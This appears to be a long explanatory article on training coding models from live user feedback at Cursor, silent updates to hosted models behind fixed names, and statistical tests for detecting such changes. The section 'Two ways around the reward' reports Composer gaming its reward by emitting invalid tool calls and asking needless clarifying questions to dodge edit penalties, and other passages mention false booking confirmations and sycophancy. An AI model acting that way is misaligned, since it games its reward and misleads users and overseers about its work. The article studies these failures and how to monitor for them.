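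Cursor's live training, which it calls real-time RL, avoids both problems. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions, turns them into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then checks the new checkpoint for significant regressions using evaluations that include CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint. The cycle takes about five hours, so users could use four or five versions in a day. They get these versions through Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model.

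A simulator can run the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts, but a live user provides only one. If that attempt fails, the model may have done badly or the task may have been hard. Jackson and colleagues write that the signal from live training is noisy even with on-policy data, and that progress requires large batches. Cassano called the process "pretty inefficient", partly because expensive chips sit idle between updates. A poor model can't learn this way, since people would stop using it and leave no feedback. For now, Cursor uses live training to improve a model that already performs well after training in simulation.

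The company reported these results from A/B tests of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits by the agent that stay in the codebase | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages from users | −3.13% |
| Latency (the user's wait) | −10.3% |

All three changes are in the right direction, but Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes, test lengths or margins of error. The first measure is also ambiguous. More edits would survive if Composer wrote better code, but also if it avoided difficult edits. Telling these apart requires knowing how often each version edited anything, which the reported results don't include. The omission matters because Composer did at one point learn to avoid risky edits.

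### Two ways around the reward

To read a file or run a command, Composer writes a tool call, an instruction in a fixed format that the editor carries out. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls, so Composer never received a negative reward for them and began to produce them on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Broken calls became more common even though nobody had rewarded them, probably because training kept lowering the probability of valid calls that ended in failure. Since probabilities add up to 1, other outputs became more likely, including broken calls, which were not penalised. The loophole resembles silence in Tab, which scores zero and is therefore better than an expected loss, although Tab's designers created that option on purpose. Cursor closed the loophole in Composer by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues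 do not explain how the team first noticed the problem.

In the other, subtler case, Composer learned to ask more clarifying questions because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. A risky edit could be penalized, and asking a question let the model put off the edit and avoid the penalty. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, so a reviewer who read a few conversations might have seen nothing wrong. But because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive never reversed, however rarely the model edited. Jackson and colleagues write that the editing rate would have fallen steeply without intervention. They caught the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilize the rate, though they do not give the new formula.

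Reward hacking can also happen without live users. During Composer 2's simulated training, Cursor saw the model start to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments or use only the terminal, and added rewards to correct such habits. According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), Cursor found more reward hacking as it trained Composer 2.5 on many more synthetic tasks. The company again relied on monitoring tools to find it.

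Jackson and colleagues think live training raises the risk, because the model can exploit any flaw in how the product collects data and converts it into rewards. They also argue that hacks are more likely to be caught. In simulation, cheating produces a higher score, but real users want their work done and will object, so each hack "essentially becomes a bug report". This is a good argument about hacks that annoy users, which probably include broken tool calls and needless questions. It is much weaker for behaviour that users like or can't see, such as the false booking confirmations in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. Jackson and colleagues make their argument conditional on a reward that "truly captures what users want", but it is difficult to know whether a reward does.

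### What a short cycle gains and loses

A developer that can ship a new checkpoint in five hours can correct a bad one the same day and quickly find out whether a change to the reward worked. By comparison, OpenAI took about four days to reverse its GPT-4o update.

The disadvantage is that nobody can study any one version for long. Common effects show up quickly at Cursor's scale. Suppose 80 percent of edits normally survive and an update raises that by 2.28 percent, to about 82 percent. If the edits were independent, an A/B test would need about 8,500 in each group to put the difference three standard errors from zero. Now suppose an update doubles the rate of a serious fault from one session in 10,000 to two in 10,000. Detecting that with the same confidence would take about 270,000 sessions in each group, and somebody would have to recognize and record the fault each time. These numbers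 are invented, but they show why a short test can establish a small average improvement and miss a rare danger.

Small losses can also add up across updates. Jackson and colleagues describe the evaluations as a check that the new version is not significantly worse than the previous one. If a test can't detect drops smaller than one point and each update lowers the score by 0.2 points, every update would pass, yet at four updates a day the model would lose 5.6 points in a week. Comparing each checkpoint with a fixed older one would reveal the decline. The clarifying questions were a real trend that needed monitoring over time, which suggests that checking each checkpoint before release was not enough by itself.

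Some harms may appear too late to affect the reward. Users typically respond within an hour of a suggested edit. If a flaw in the code causes a failure two weeks later, Cursor could have shipped 67 more checkpoints by then, and the original edit would have entered training as a success. To learn from the failure, the company would have to trace it to that edit and to the checkpoint that produced it. Tracking accepted code for longer would help, but it would also slow the feedback.

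Cursor expects this tension to grow. As agents take on longer tasks, they may return to the user only every few hours. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer, because the user will judge a complete result. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that the team was shortening the cycle while it found stable settings, but would eventually have to lengthen it. So the five-hour cycle may suit only the short tasks of early 2026.

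The people who supply the feedback also differ from the people who receive the updates. In its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, Cursor promises not to train on the data of customers who turn on Privacy Mode. If the mode is off, the company may use their prompts, code and actions in the editor. Firms with sensitive code have a reason to turn it on, so their programmers are probably underrepresented in the rewards. If the updated model handles their kind of work badly, the training signal may not reflect it.

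### Accepted code and approved advice

A programmer keeping an edit is usually better evidence of benefit than a user giving advice a thumbs up. The programmer can run the code and discard it if the tests fail, while someone who asks a chatbot for personal advice has no such test. Flattery is also less useful in a code editor, because praise does not make a broken program work. Training on accepted code should therefore carry less risk of sycophancy than training GPT-4o on thumbs ratings did.

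But acceptance shows only that the code seemed good enough at the time to the person who accepted it. People may judge a short Tab suggestion in a second. A function with a security hole can pass every test its author thought of and stay in the codebase for years, still counted as a success. This may hurt colleagues who have to maintain the code or customers whose data leaks, but neither group sends Cursor a signal. Persistence also partly reflects neglect, since people leave code alone when they have forgotten about it.

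Dissatisfied follow-ups are closer to the approval that OpenAI measured. A model could reduce them by doing better work, or by reporting its work so confidently that users stop checking it. The outcome depends largely on how Cursor combines its signals, which outsiders don't know. Cassano declined to describe the reward signal when the interviewer asked about it. One of Cursor's evaluations grades the quality of code and comments. Others test whether Composer understands ambiguous requests and refrains from editing when a user only asked a question. These could catch faults that users overlook, but Jackson and colleagues don't specify which of them a checkpoint must pass every five hours.

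### Slower loops and experiments

Meta has retrained a model less often, for a product whose use is much less closely tied to users' benefit. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters for users to chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Eight of them came after the public launch in July 2024. In seven-day A/B tests, seven of those eight increased both the breadth and the depth of users' engagement, with gains of up to 8.8 percent in breadth and 19.4 percent in depth.

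Although engagement was the goal, Meta took its main reward from trained annotators who compared replies, rather than directly from users' reactions. This gave Meta more control, for instance to filter out pairs of replies that differed too much in length or number of emoji, so that the reward model would not learn to prefer long replies or emoji. The team also tried several signals from users, including love reactions and thumbs down, and found them noisy even after extensive filtering. It kept predictions of just two, a thumbs up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, and used them to select training examples. The models also became better at staying in character, and violations of their instructions fell from 26.6 to 5.8 percent.

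A week-long test can show whether people chat more, but it is a poor way to tell whether chatting more is good for them. Meta's slower process shares this weakness with OpenAI's A/B tests of GPT-4o. More time for scrutiny helps only if the developer uses it to measure something other than what it is optimising for.

Cognition, which also makes coding models, gave an unfinished version of SWE-1.6 to only a small subset of users. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* reports that reinforcement learning had left the model prone to overthinking and to checking its own work excessively. Cognition planned to use feedback from these users to adjust the model's behaviour while training continued.

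Outside these companies, researchers have mostly had to work without live users. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) reproduced Cursor's method for Tab with open software. The team modified a code-completion plugin to report whether a user accepted each suggestion within ten seconds, but had too little real traffic, so it used another language model to score the completions. After training on about 3,000 examples, a model with 1.5 billion weights improved from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, passing the 6.5 scored by a model from the same family with 32 billion. Because the AI judge supplied both the rewards and the final scores, some of the gain may be specific to its way of scoring. The experiment shows that the training loop works, but not how real programmers would have responded.

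Other researchers use recorded conversations. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses a user's next message as a clue to what was wrong with the model's reply, and trains the model towards the answer it would have given had it seen that message first. Training on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, improved the model's results on standard benchmarks for alignment and instruction following without making it worse at other things. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also found clear improvements from users' written feedback and long-term conversation history. Both papers used fixed data, so neither could show what happens when an updated model changes how users behave and then learns from the result. The second paper predicts "major gains" from a continually updated model but did not test one.

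*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes such a loop for cases where the developer cannot observe the user's environment. The deployed model collects text about what happened, such as error messages. The developer extracts lessons from this text, trains them into the weights and releases the new version to collect more. The loop would not need clicks or numerical scores, but the developer would still depend on feedback from the environment to learn what went wrong.

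It is unclear whether Cursor still retrains its models this way. SpaceX, whose AI division makes Grok, completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and the editor was renamed Grok Build on 30 November (Engadget, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026). Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* describes a model that the two companies released together. The post mentions fine-tuning on examples written by an earlier Grok and reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, but not training on live users.

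## Hosted models that change under the same name

Programmers who name a particular model in their code usually expect to keep getting that model, unlike users of Cursor's Auto setting, who let the company choose. In the summer of 2023, many users suspected that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, had changed, because it seemed to be getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) drew wide attention to the issue by showing large differences between two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart.

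### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen and colleagues sent the same prompts to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI offered through its API. They used the default system prompt and set the temperature to 0.1 to limit randomness in the answers. The table gives most of the GPT-4 results from the revised version of their paper.

| Task | Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
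| Say whether a number is prime | Correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Count the "happy" numbers in a range | Correct | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions | Answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| The same questions inside a jailbreak, a prompt meant to defeat refusals | Answered directly | 78.0% | 31.0% |
| Opinion survey | Answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Easy programming problems | Ran as written and passed the tests | 52.0% | 10.0% |
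| Questions that need several Wikipedia searches | Matched the correct answer | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |

(A number is happy if you eventually reach 1 by replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits, over and over.)

GPT-4 got worse at some tasks and better at others. Its score on Wikipedia questions rose steeply. It also refused sensitive questions more often, which was presumably what OpenAI wanted. GPT-3.5 often changed in the opposite direction, improving from 49.6 to 76.2 percent on questions about prime numbers.

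An average can also hide many changed answers. On the medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 4 points, but 12.2 percent of its answers changed, so the June version had corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. Some of these changes are due to chance. To see how many, Chen and colleagues gave each version of GPT-3.5 the opinion survey twice. The March version's answers differed between runs on 2.8 percent of questions and the June version's on 7.0 percent, whereas answers differed between the two versions on 27 percent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this the closest published counterpart to its own check of how much a model appears to change when nothing has changed.

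### A test that contained only primes

The figures that spread in 2023 showed a larger drop than those in the table. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that, in the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 97.6 percent to 2.4 percent. But all 500 numbers in that test were prime, so the right answer was always yes.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the original test used only prime numbers. They tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime", while the June version almost always guessed "composite". Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites of their own, and on the combined set accuracy fell from 84 percent for the March version to 51 percent for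 the June version.

A little arithmetic shows why the figures changed so much. If a share s of the test numbers are prime, then

accuracy = s·a + (1 − s)·c

where a is the share of primes that the model gets right and c is the share of composites. In the first test s was 1, so c had no effect, and a model that answered yes to everything would have scored 100 percent. With equal numbers of primes and composites, the same model scores 50.

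In the revised test, the June version called nearly 99 percent of the numbers composite. It therefore classified 2.4 percent of the primes and 99.8 percent of the composites correctly, for an overall score of 51.1 percent. The March version scored 84.0 percent overall, so if it still got 97.6 percent of the primes right, it got about 70 percent of the composites right.

This is much better than Narayanan and Kapoor found, probably because they chose harder composites, with no factors below 30. Chen and colleagues sampled from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About two thirds of those end in an even digit or a 5, so a model that labelled only these as composite and everything else as prime would score 67 percent on the composites. Chen and colleagues' published transcripts are consistent with this. The March version correctly rejected 16,450 as even and 9,175 as divisible by 5,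 but its output wrongly stated that 3 does not divide 4,323.

### Behaviour and capability

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what a model can do (its capabilities) from what it does in response to a particular prompt (its behaviour). Models acquire capabilities mostly in pre-training, which takes months and which developers do not repeat for an existing model. Developers fine-tune models often and at low cost, which can draw out or suppress capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected updates to change GPT-4's behaviour much more than its capabilities.

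The programming results support Narayanan and Kapoor. The prompt asked for "the code only", but the June version added formatting marks before and after its code, probably so that it would display neatly in a chat window. These marks made the code fail when the researchers ran it. Narayanan and Kapoor had objected that the first version of the study did not check whether the code was otherwise correct. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the March version solved 52 percent of the problems and the June version solved 70 percent, so the model had improved at programming even though it followed this instruction less well.

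Chen and colleagues found something similar with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. They ran both mathematics tasks with and without the request to think step by step.

| GPT-4's accuracy | Without the request | With the request |
|---|---|---|
| Primes, March | 59.6% | 84.0% |
| Primes, June | 51.0% | 51.1% |
| Happy numbers, March | 27.0% | 83.6% |
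| Happy numbers, June | 32.0% | 35.2% |

The June version of GPT-4 mostly ignored the request to work through the problem. The average reply to a question about a prime fell from 638 characters in March to 4 in June, the length of "[No]". Without the request, the June version did slightly better than the March version at counting happy numbers. So most of the apparent loss came from GPT-4 usually not working through problems when asked to.

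Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this change on the prime numbers but thought it made little difference, because even the March version only appeared to check. It listed all the primes it needed to try as factors, then gave an answer without dividing by any of them. They concluded that all four models were "equally awful" at the task. That seems fair for numbers with large factors, but it would be wrong for happy numbers, a task that Chen and colleagues added after the critique. Writing out steps tripled the March version's accuracy on that task, so the steps must have contributed to the calculation.

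None of this proves that the June version had lost an ability. Showing that would require trying many different prompts and failing with all of them, and Chen and colleagues tried only two. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) later summarized their view in a set of slides, saying that there was no evidence of lost capability and that users needed slightly different prompts to bring it out. But until someone finds such a prompt, a program with a fixed prompt gets wrong answers whether or not the model has lost the ability, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that this was little comfort.

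Chen and colleagues compared two dated snapshots that OpenAI openly offered side by side, so the study also did not reveal a secret change to a model. Their results show how much can change when a provider moves users from one version to the next, but not that a fixed version changed. Zaharia confirmed that he and his co-authors were not accusing OpenAI of degrading GPT-4 on purpose.

Large changes may also be less common than the table suggests. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier project, ChatLog, that tracked ChatGPT on common benchmarks and found that most shifts were under 5 percent. The biggest changes in their own study came where GPT-4 started or stopped following an instruction, or became more likely to refuse.

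### Aliases that move

The simplest way for a provider to change the weights behind a name is to point an alias at a new model version, as OpenAI openly did in March 2025 with `chatgpt-4o-latest`. Customers can at least tell from a name like this that the model may change, though not when or by how much.

Kirgis and colleagues found a very large change when they checked whether tests of the same model name give consistent results over time. They tested `gpt-5-chat-latest` in early October 2025 and compared their results with those from Spiral-Bench, which had used the same name and the same 14 opening prompts in mid-August. In conversations with a simulated user who was losing touch with reality, the model showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour in August, and roughly ten times as much helpful behaviour as harmful behaviour in October.

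GPT-4o behaved almost identically in both months, and a change in the simulated user or in the grading would probably have affected its results too. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had changed GPT-5 behind the alias, but the comparison can't show whether it had changed the weights or only the instructions and software around them.

### A dated name that Google redirected

Developers expect a model name with a date in it to keep referring to the same model. On 6 May 2025, Google released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 05-06 in its name. Kilpatrick (2025) told developers in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* that the previous version, 03-25, "now points to the most recent version (05-06)", so programs that used the 03-25 name were switched to the new model. He added that developers did not need to do anything to use the improved model.

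Google had therefore disclosed the redirect, but without advance notice and in a place that was easy to miss. Willison (2025) rushed out an update to his software to support the new name, then read to the end of the post and realized that the update was unnecessary. Many developers found out when their programs started to behave differently. On Google's developer forum, the user who started the thread *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* accused the company of a serious breach of trust, arguing that a date in a name signals to customers that the version is fixed, as it does at OpenAI and Anthropic. Others replied that Google had warned in its documentation that previews could change without notice. Google had broken an industry convention but not a written promise. It responded on the thread eight days later that it would take the feedback into account.

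Users could detect the substitution because Google's API returned the name of the model that had answered. According to a later post in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, the March model was still available under its original name on Vertex AI, Google's platform for business customers. With random sampling turned off as far as possible, the developer who wrote the post got completely different outputs from the two dated names on Vertex AI. If that is right, the same name led to different weights on two Google services.

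### What happens when a version retires

Google now routinely redirects requests when it retires a model. Google (2026) listed Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash as deprecated in its release notes for 8 October 2026, and stated that it automatically sends requests for them to Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash. These names contain version numbers instead of dates, but a program that requests a deprecated model still gets a different one.

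Alternatively, the provider can let requests for the old model fail. Google gave 11 days' notice when it announced on 26 February 2026 that it would retire Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 9 March. A user complained in *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* that this was less than the two weeks that Google's documentation promised for previews. According to *Gemini 3 Pro Preview Is Being Deprecated* (Jessie, 2026), a migration guide from a vendor of access to AI models, Google was due to move the alias `gemini-pro-latest` to Gemini 3.1 Pro on 6 March. Customers who used the alias would get the new model that day without doing anything, while those who had named the exact version would get the old one until the 9th and then see errors.

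Other software can also make the substitution. After the retirement, the developers of the code editor Zed removed Gemini 3 Pro Preview from its model list. Feldman explains in *Remove deprecated Gemini 3 Pro Preview* that the editor would treat the old name in a user's settings as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zed's release notes mentioned this, but a user who didn't read them could keep seeing the old name in a settings file while using the new model.

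A redirect keeps programs running, which helps if the new model does the job equally well. If it does not, the owner may not find out for some time. One developer in the Gemini thread would have preferred the old endpoint to go offline, because an outage is obvious at once, whereas a change in behaviour can take hours to debug.

People who use a chat product instead of an API have even less information about model changes, since they often see only a general name such as GPT-4o and depend on the company to announce updates. OpenAI did little to publicize the sycophantic update of April 2025. Poor documentation was already a concern in July 2023, when Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had become less capable but thought the lack of release notes might be "the biggest story here". He asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed every few months in undocumented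 ways.

### The "lazy" GPT-4 of late 2023

When a provider publishes little about its updates, users tend to infer them from the model's answers, and they can be mistaken. In late 2023, many users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy. Digital Trends reprinted a 28 November post whose author said GPT-4 had refused to convert a file because the file was too long, and had written only the first three lines of a table.

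On 8 December, OpenAI (2023) replied through ChatGPT's account on X that it had not updated the model since 11 November, that the laziness was not intentional and that it was looking into a fix. One user asked how a model could change its behaviour if nobody had changed anything. OpenAI clarified, in a post that Search Engine Roundtable reprinted, that it did not mean the model "has somehow changed itself". It said differences in behaviour could be subtle and affect only some prompts, so customers and employees might take a long time to notice them.

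If OpenAI's statement was accurate, new weights cannot explain anything that began after 11 November. But the update of 11 November, or an earlier one, could still have made GPT-4 lazier. The post about the unfinished table came 17 days after that update, and The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* reported that users had been complaining for months. OpenAI's remark about slow discovery fits this explanation. Alternatively, the model may have been no lazier than before, and people may have started to look for laziness once others mentioned it. OpenAI's posts referred only to the model, so a change to the system prompt is also possible.

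*Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’* (Nagpaul, 2024) reports Altman's announcement in February 2024, which suggests that OpenAI had found a real problem. If so, users were right about the behaviour, even if many were wrong about when it had changed. When complaints become common is a poor guide to when a model was updated.

### What builders and researchers lose

Software that uses a language model often depends on the exact form of its replies. The Wikipedia task in Chen and colleagues' study ran on LangChain, a popular toolkit for building such software, which required each reply to follow a set format. In one example, the March version of GPT-4 found the correct answer but wrote it in the wrong format, so LangChain returned an error. Such errors help explain the March version's score of 1.2 percent. The June update improved results on this task but broke programs that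 required bare code. A developer could hardly have predicted either effect from a general description of the new model.

The Gemini redirect caused similar trouble in working products. Developers in the forum thread reported that some requests now took more than five minutes instead of 20 seconds, and that others failed because the new model used up its output limit on reasoning. A paying customer wrote in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* that he had spent hours looking for a fault in his own code. Threads like this mostly attract people with problems, so we can't use it to estimate how many programs broke.

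Techzine's *Google’s new AI model harms victim support* describes a more serious case. Jack Darcy, an Australian developer, was working on a platform for victims of sexual violence, who need to describe what happened to them. After the May release, the settings that let developers adjust Gemini's safety filters appeared to stop working, and applications like his malfunctioned. The fault could have been in the filters, the new weights or both. Darcy could not restore the earlier filters and weights himself.

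A redirect can make a published result wrong even when the researchers made no mistake. Someone who tested the 03-25 name through the Gemini API on 7 May 2025 would have reported the scores of a different model. The forum thread gives an example from a benchmark of how well models recall long stories. The scores listed for the March and May previews became almost identical because both names now led to the same model. An experimental version of the March model, which Google had not redirected, kept its much higher score of about 90 percent on texts of 120,000 tokens.

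Kirgis and colleagues conclude from their reversed result that testing models for safety is "practically for naught" when the model can change the next day. This is too strong for fixed snapshots, since a result remains true of the version that produced it, but it is a reasonable worry about aliases. A reader who used the August results to judge GPT-5 in October would have had the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour backwards.

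The dispute over prime numbers shows that researchers can check earlier findings more thoroughly when old versions remain available. Chen and colleagues had published their prompts and the models' replies, and OpenAI still offered the March snapshot, so Narayanan and Kapoor could test it on the composite numbers that the first test had left out. At the time, OpenAI kept its snapshots for only a few months. The maintainers of Aider, a programming assistant with a widely cited benchmark, could not retest Google's March Gemini model, however. According to the forum thread, Google had already redirected the model's name when they discovered that they had miscalculated the cost of running it, so they could not repeat the test to correct the figure.

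## Detecting from outside that a model has changed

When Google redirected the March Gemini model, its API at least returned the name of the model that had answered. If a provider changes a model and keeps the name, customers can detect the change only from the responses. They could run the same benchmark every day and compare the scores. According to Chauvin and colleagues' paper on log probabilities, a project called DailyBench tested five models this way four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Newer statistical methods can detect a single step of fine-tuning for a few dollars a year or less, though they can't identify what has changed.

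### Comparing two samples

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) formulates the problem in a way that later researchers have adopted. A model with fixed weights, instructions and settings gives each possible response to a prompt with a certain probability. This distribution is P for a reference version and Q for the service under test. An auditor who cannot see either distribution can still collect responses from both and test whether P = Q. The reference can be an open-weight model that the auditor runs, or the same service at an earlier date. Comparison with an earlier date can reveal an update, but only if someone saved responses beforehand.

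Two samples will differ somewhat even when P and Q are identical, so the auditor can use a permutation test to estimate how much difference chance alone produces. The auditor measures the difference between the samples, then pools all the responses, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and measures again. After many random splits, the p-value is the share of splits with a difference at least as large as the original difference. If the p-value falls below a threshold chosen in advance, often 0.05, the auditor concludes that the distributions differ. At that threshold, about 5 percent of tests on an unchanged model raise a false alarm. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real change.

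A permutation test can't produce convincing evidence from very small samples. There are only 20 ways to split six responses into two groups of three, and swapping the groups doesn't change the size of the difference between them. The p-value therefore can't fall below 2/20, or 0.1, however different the new responses look. Ten responses from each period allow 184,756 splits, so the p-value can fall much lower.

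### Why identical requests get different answers

Much of the variation is deliberate, because the software draws tokens at random. Setting the temperature to 0 makes it always take the token with the highest score, but the scores themselves also fluctuate. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Batch size can change the order in which the chips add up numbers, and because computers round as they go, a different order can produce a slightly different total. Successive requests may also reach different chips. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025, the probabilities it returned fluctuated around a steady average.

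A different answer at temperature 0 does not prove that the model has changed. *Silent Updates* points out that a temperature of 0 or a fixed random seed can reduce variation within one snapshot, but cannot guarantee that the provider will keep serving that snapshot.

### Model equality testing

Gao and colleagues compare whole passages of text. In their standard test, the model continues 25 short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages, writing up to 50 tokens each time at a temperature of 1. The auditor collects an average of ten continuations per extract from each source. The measure of difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

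MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two responses from the reference, z and z′ are two from the service, and E is an average over pairs of responses to the same prompt. The function k counts the positions at which two responses have the same token. (The researchers also rescale it, which doesn't affect the idea.)

Suppose two reference responses match at 20 of 50 positions on average, and so do two responses from the service. If a reference response and a service response match at only 15 on average, the MMD is 20 + 20 − 2 × 15 = 10. For an unchanged model, all three averages would be about 20 and the MMD would be close to 0. The test doesn't involve judging which responses are better, so it also works for tasks that have no right answer.

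In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent when the host had quantized the model (stored its weights at lower precision to save money) or added a hidden watermark to its text. It was much weaker when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It detected fine-tuning of a Llama model with 8 billion weights more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the test used Wikipedia text.

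In the summer of 2024, the researchers then audited 31 endpoints through which nine companies served four of Meta's Llama models. They compared each with the weights Meta had released and found that 11 differed. Every endpoint they tested at Perplexity failed, and one of them was about as far from Meta's version of the model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the hosts that passed every test. The paper discloses this and says the company did not know about the research before publication.

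This audit compared endpoints with published weights at a single point in time, so it doesn't show that any of the 11 had changed. Monitoring an endpoint for updates would require repeating the test, and the cost of thousands of long responses adds up.

### Reading the probabilities behind one token

Some APIs return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. These are the logarithms of the probabilities at a temperature of 1, and they contain far more information than the sampled token. Suppose an update lowers a token's probability from 60 to 59 percent. An auditor who sees only the sampled tokens would need about 43,000 responses from each version to put the difference three standard errors from zero. With log probabilities, the auditor can see the token's log probability fall from about −0.51 to −0.53 and only has to average out small fluctuations in the returned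 values.

Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x" and ask for one token of output. They repeat this N times in each of two periods and average each token's log probability. Their statistic is

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ(1) − āᵢ(2)|

where n is the number of different tokens that appear in the results, and āᵢ(1) and āᵢ(2) are the average log probabilities of token i in the first and second periods. The API lists only the top few tokens, so a token may be missing from some responses. The researchers then give it the lowest value in that response, since its true value cannot be higher.

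For example, if three tokens average −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 in the first period and −0.6, −1.0 and −3.3 in the second, the absolute differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and S is 0.2. A permutation test shows whether 0.2 exceeds that endpoint's usual fluctuation.

A one-letter prompt can reveal an update meant to improve, say, medical advice, because ordinary fine-tuning alters nearly all the weights, whatever its purpose. In the researchers' experiments, the best of the longer prompts improved accuracy by only about one percentage point.

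The main drawback is that most APIs don't return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found them at 164 of the 710 endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers. These included all of xAI's models, the GPT-4.1 series and many open-weight models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) listed Anthropic among the providers that offered none.

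### Prompts with two tied answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes the third method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), which needs only the text of the response. A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens tie for the highest score as the first token of the reply. At a temperature near 0, an ordinary prompt produces the same first token every time, even after a small change in the weights. A border input produces different first tokens when it is sent repeatedly, and a small change in the weights can make it produce the same one every time.

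The formula for token probabilities shows why. If the score of one token is higher than the other's by d, and no other token is close, the software picks the higher-scoring one with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

If an update opens a gap of 0.01 between two tied tokens, the favoured token comes up 50.2 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, which is almost impossible to distinguish from half. At a temperature of 0.01 it comes up 73 percent of the time, and at 0.001 nearly always. If the update instead narrows a gap from 1 to 0.99, the favoured token comes up essentially every time at these low temperatures, both before and after, so the auditor can't detect the change. The researchers prove more generally that as the temperature approaches 0, the signal-to-noise ratio falls to zero for ordinary prompts, but grows without limit for border inputs, where the top tokens are tied, after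 almost any small update.

Exact ties should almost never occur between scores that can take any value, but they do in practice because computers round the scores and because of the fluctuations described above. An auditor can find them without any knowledge of the model by sending thousands of very short prompts, three times each at a temperature of 0, and keeping those that produce more than one answer. The auditor then samples each of these border inputs 50 times to record its normal mixture of answers, and later sends it three more times to check for a change. The researchers found at least one border input on 78 percent of 131 endpoints.

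When two tokens, A and B, are tied on a border input, an unchanged model outputs each half the time. Three samples from it match (AAA or BBB) with a probability of 1/8 + 1/8, or 25 percent. If an update has broken the tie, the three samples always match, so one matching set multiplies the odds of a change by only four. Matching sets on five independent border inputs multiply the odds by 1,024, because an unchanged model produces them with a probability of 0.25⁵, or about 0.1 percent.

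Even a 0.1 percent chance matters when a monitor runs continuously. With hourly checks, an unchanged model would produce this result about nine times a year. The simplest rule in the researchers' theory raises an alarm if any token appears in only one of the two samples. With so few draws, that rule would give a false alarm in about 76 percent of checks on five such prompts.

In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues instead calculated the distance between the old and new mixtures for each prompt and averaged the results. This distance, called total variation, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the tokens' shares. In the example, three identical answers give a distance of 0.5 and a two-to-one split gives about 0.17. An unchanged model therefore averages 0.25, and a model whose ties have all been broken in favour of A or B averages 0.5.

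### Accuracy and cost on TinyChange

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to compare methods in their log-probability study. It consists of open-weight models and copies altered by fine-tuning, deleting some of the weights or adding random noise to them. The mildest fine-tuning is one step on one example, taken from real conversations with GPT-4 so that the change would be subtle. The log-probability study used 290 altered copies of five models with up to 8 billion weights. The border-input study used nine models, with even smaller deletions and less noise.

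Both studies report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a test on an altered model gives a higher score than a test on an unaltered one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method would give 1. The costs are for hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Study | Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | Log probabilities after one letter | 0.915 | $0.14 |
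| Log probabilities | 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Log probabilities | Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |
| Border inputs | Border inputs (five prompts, three draws each) | 0.90 | $2.20 |
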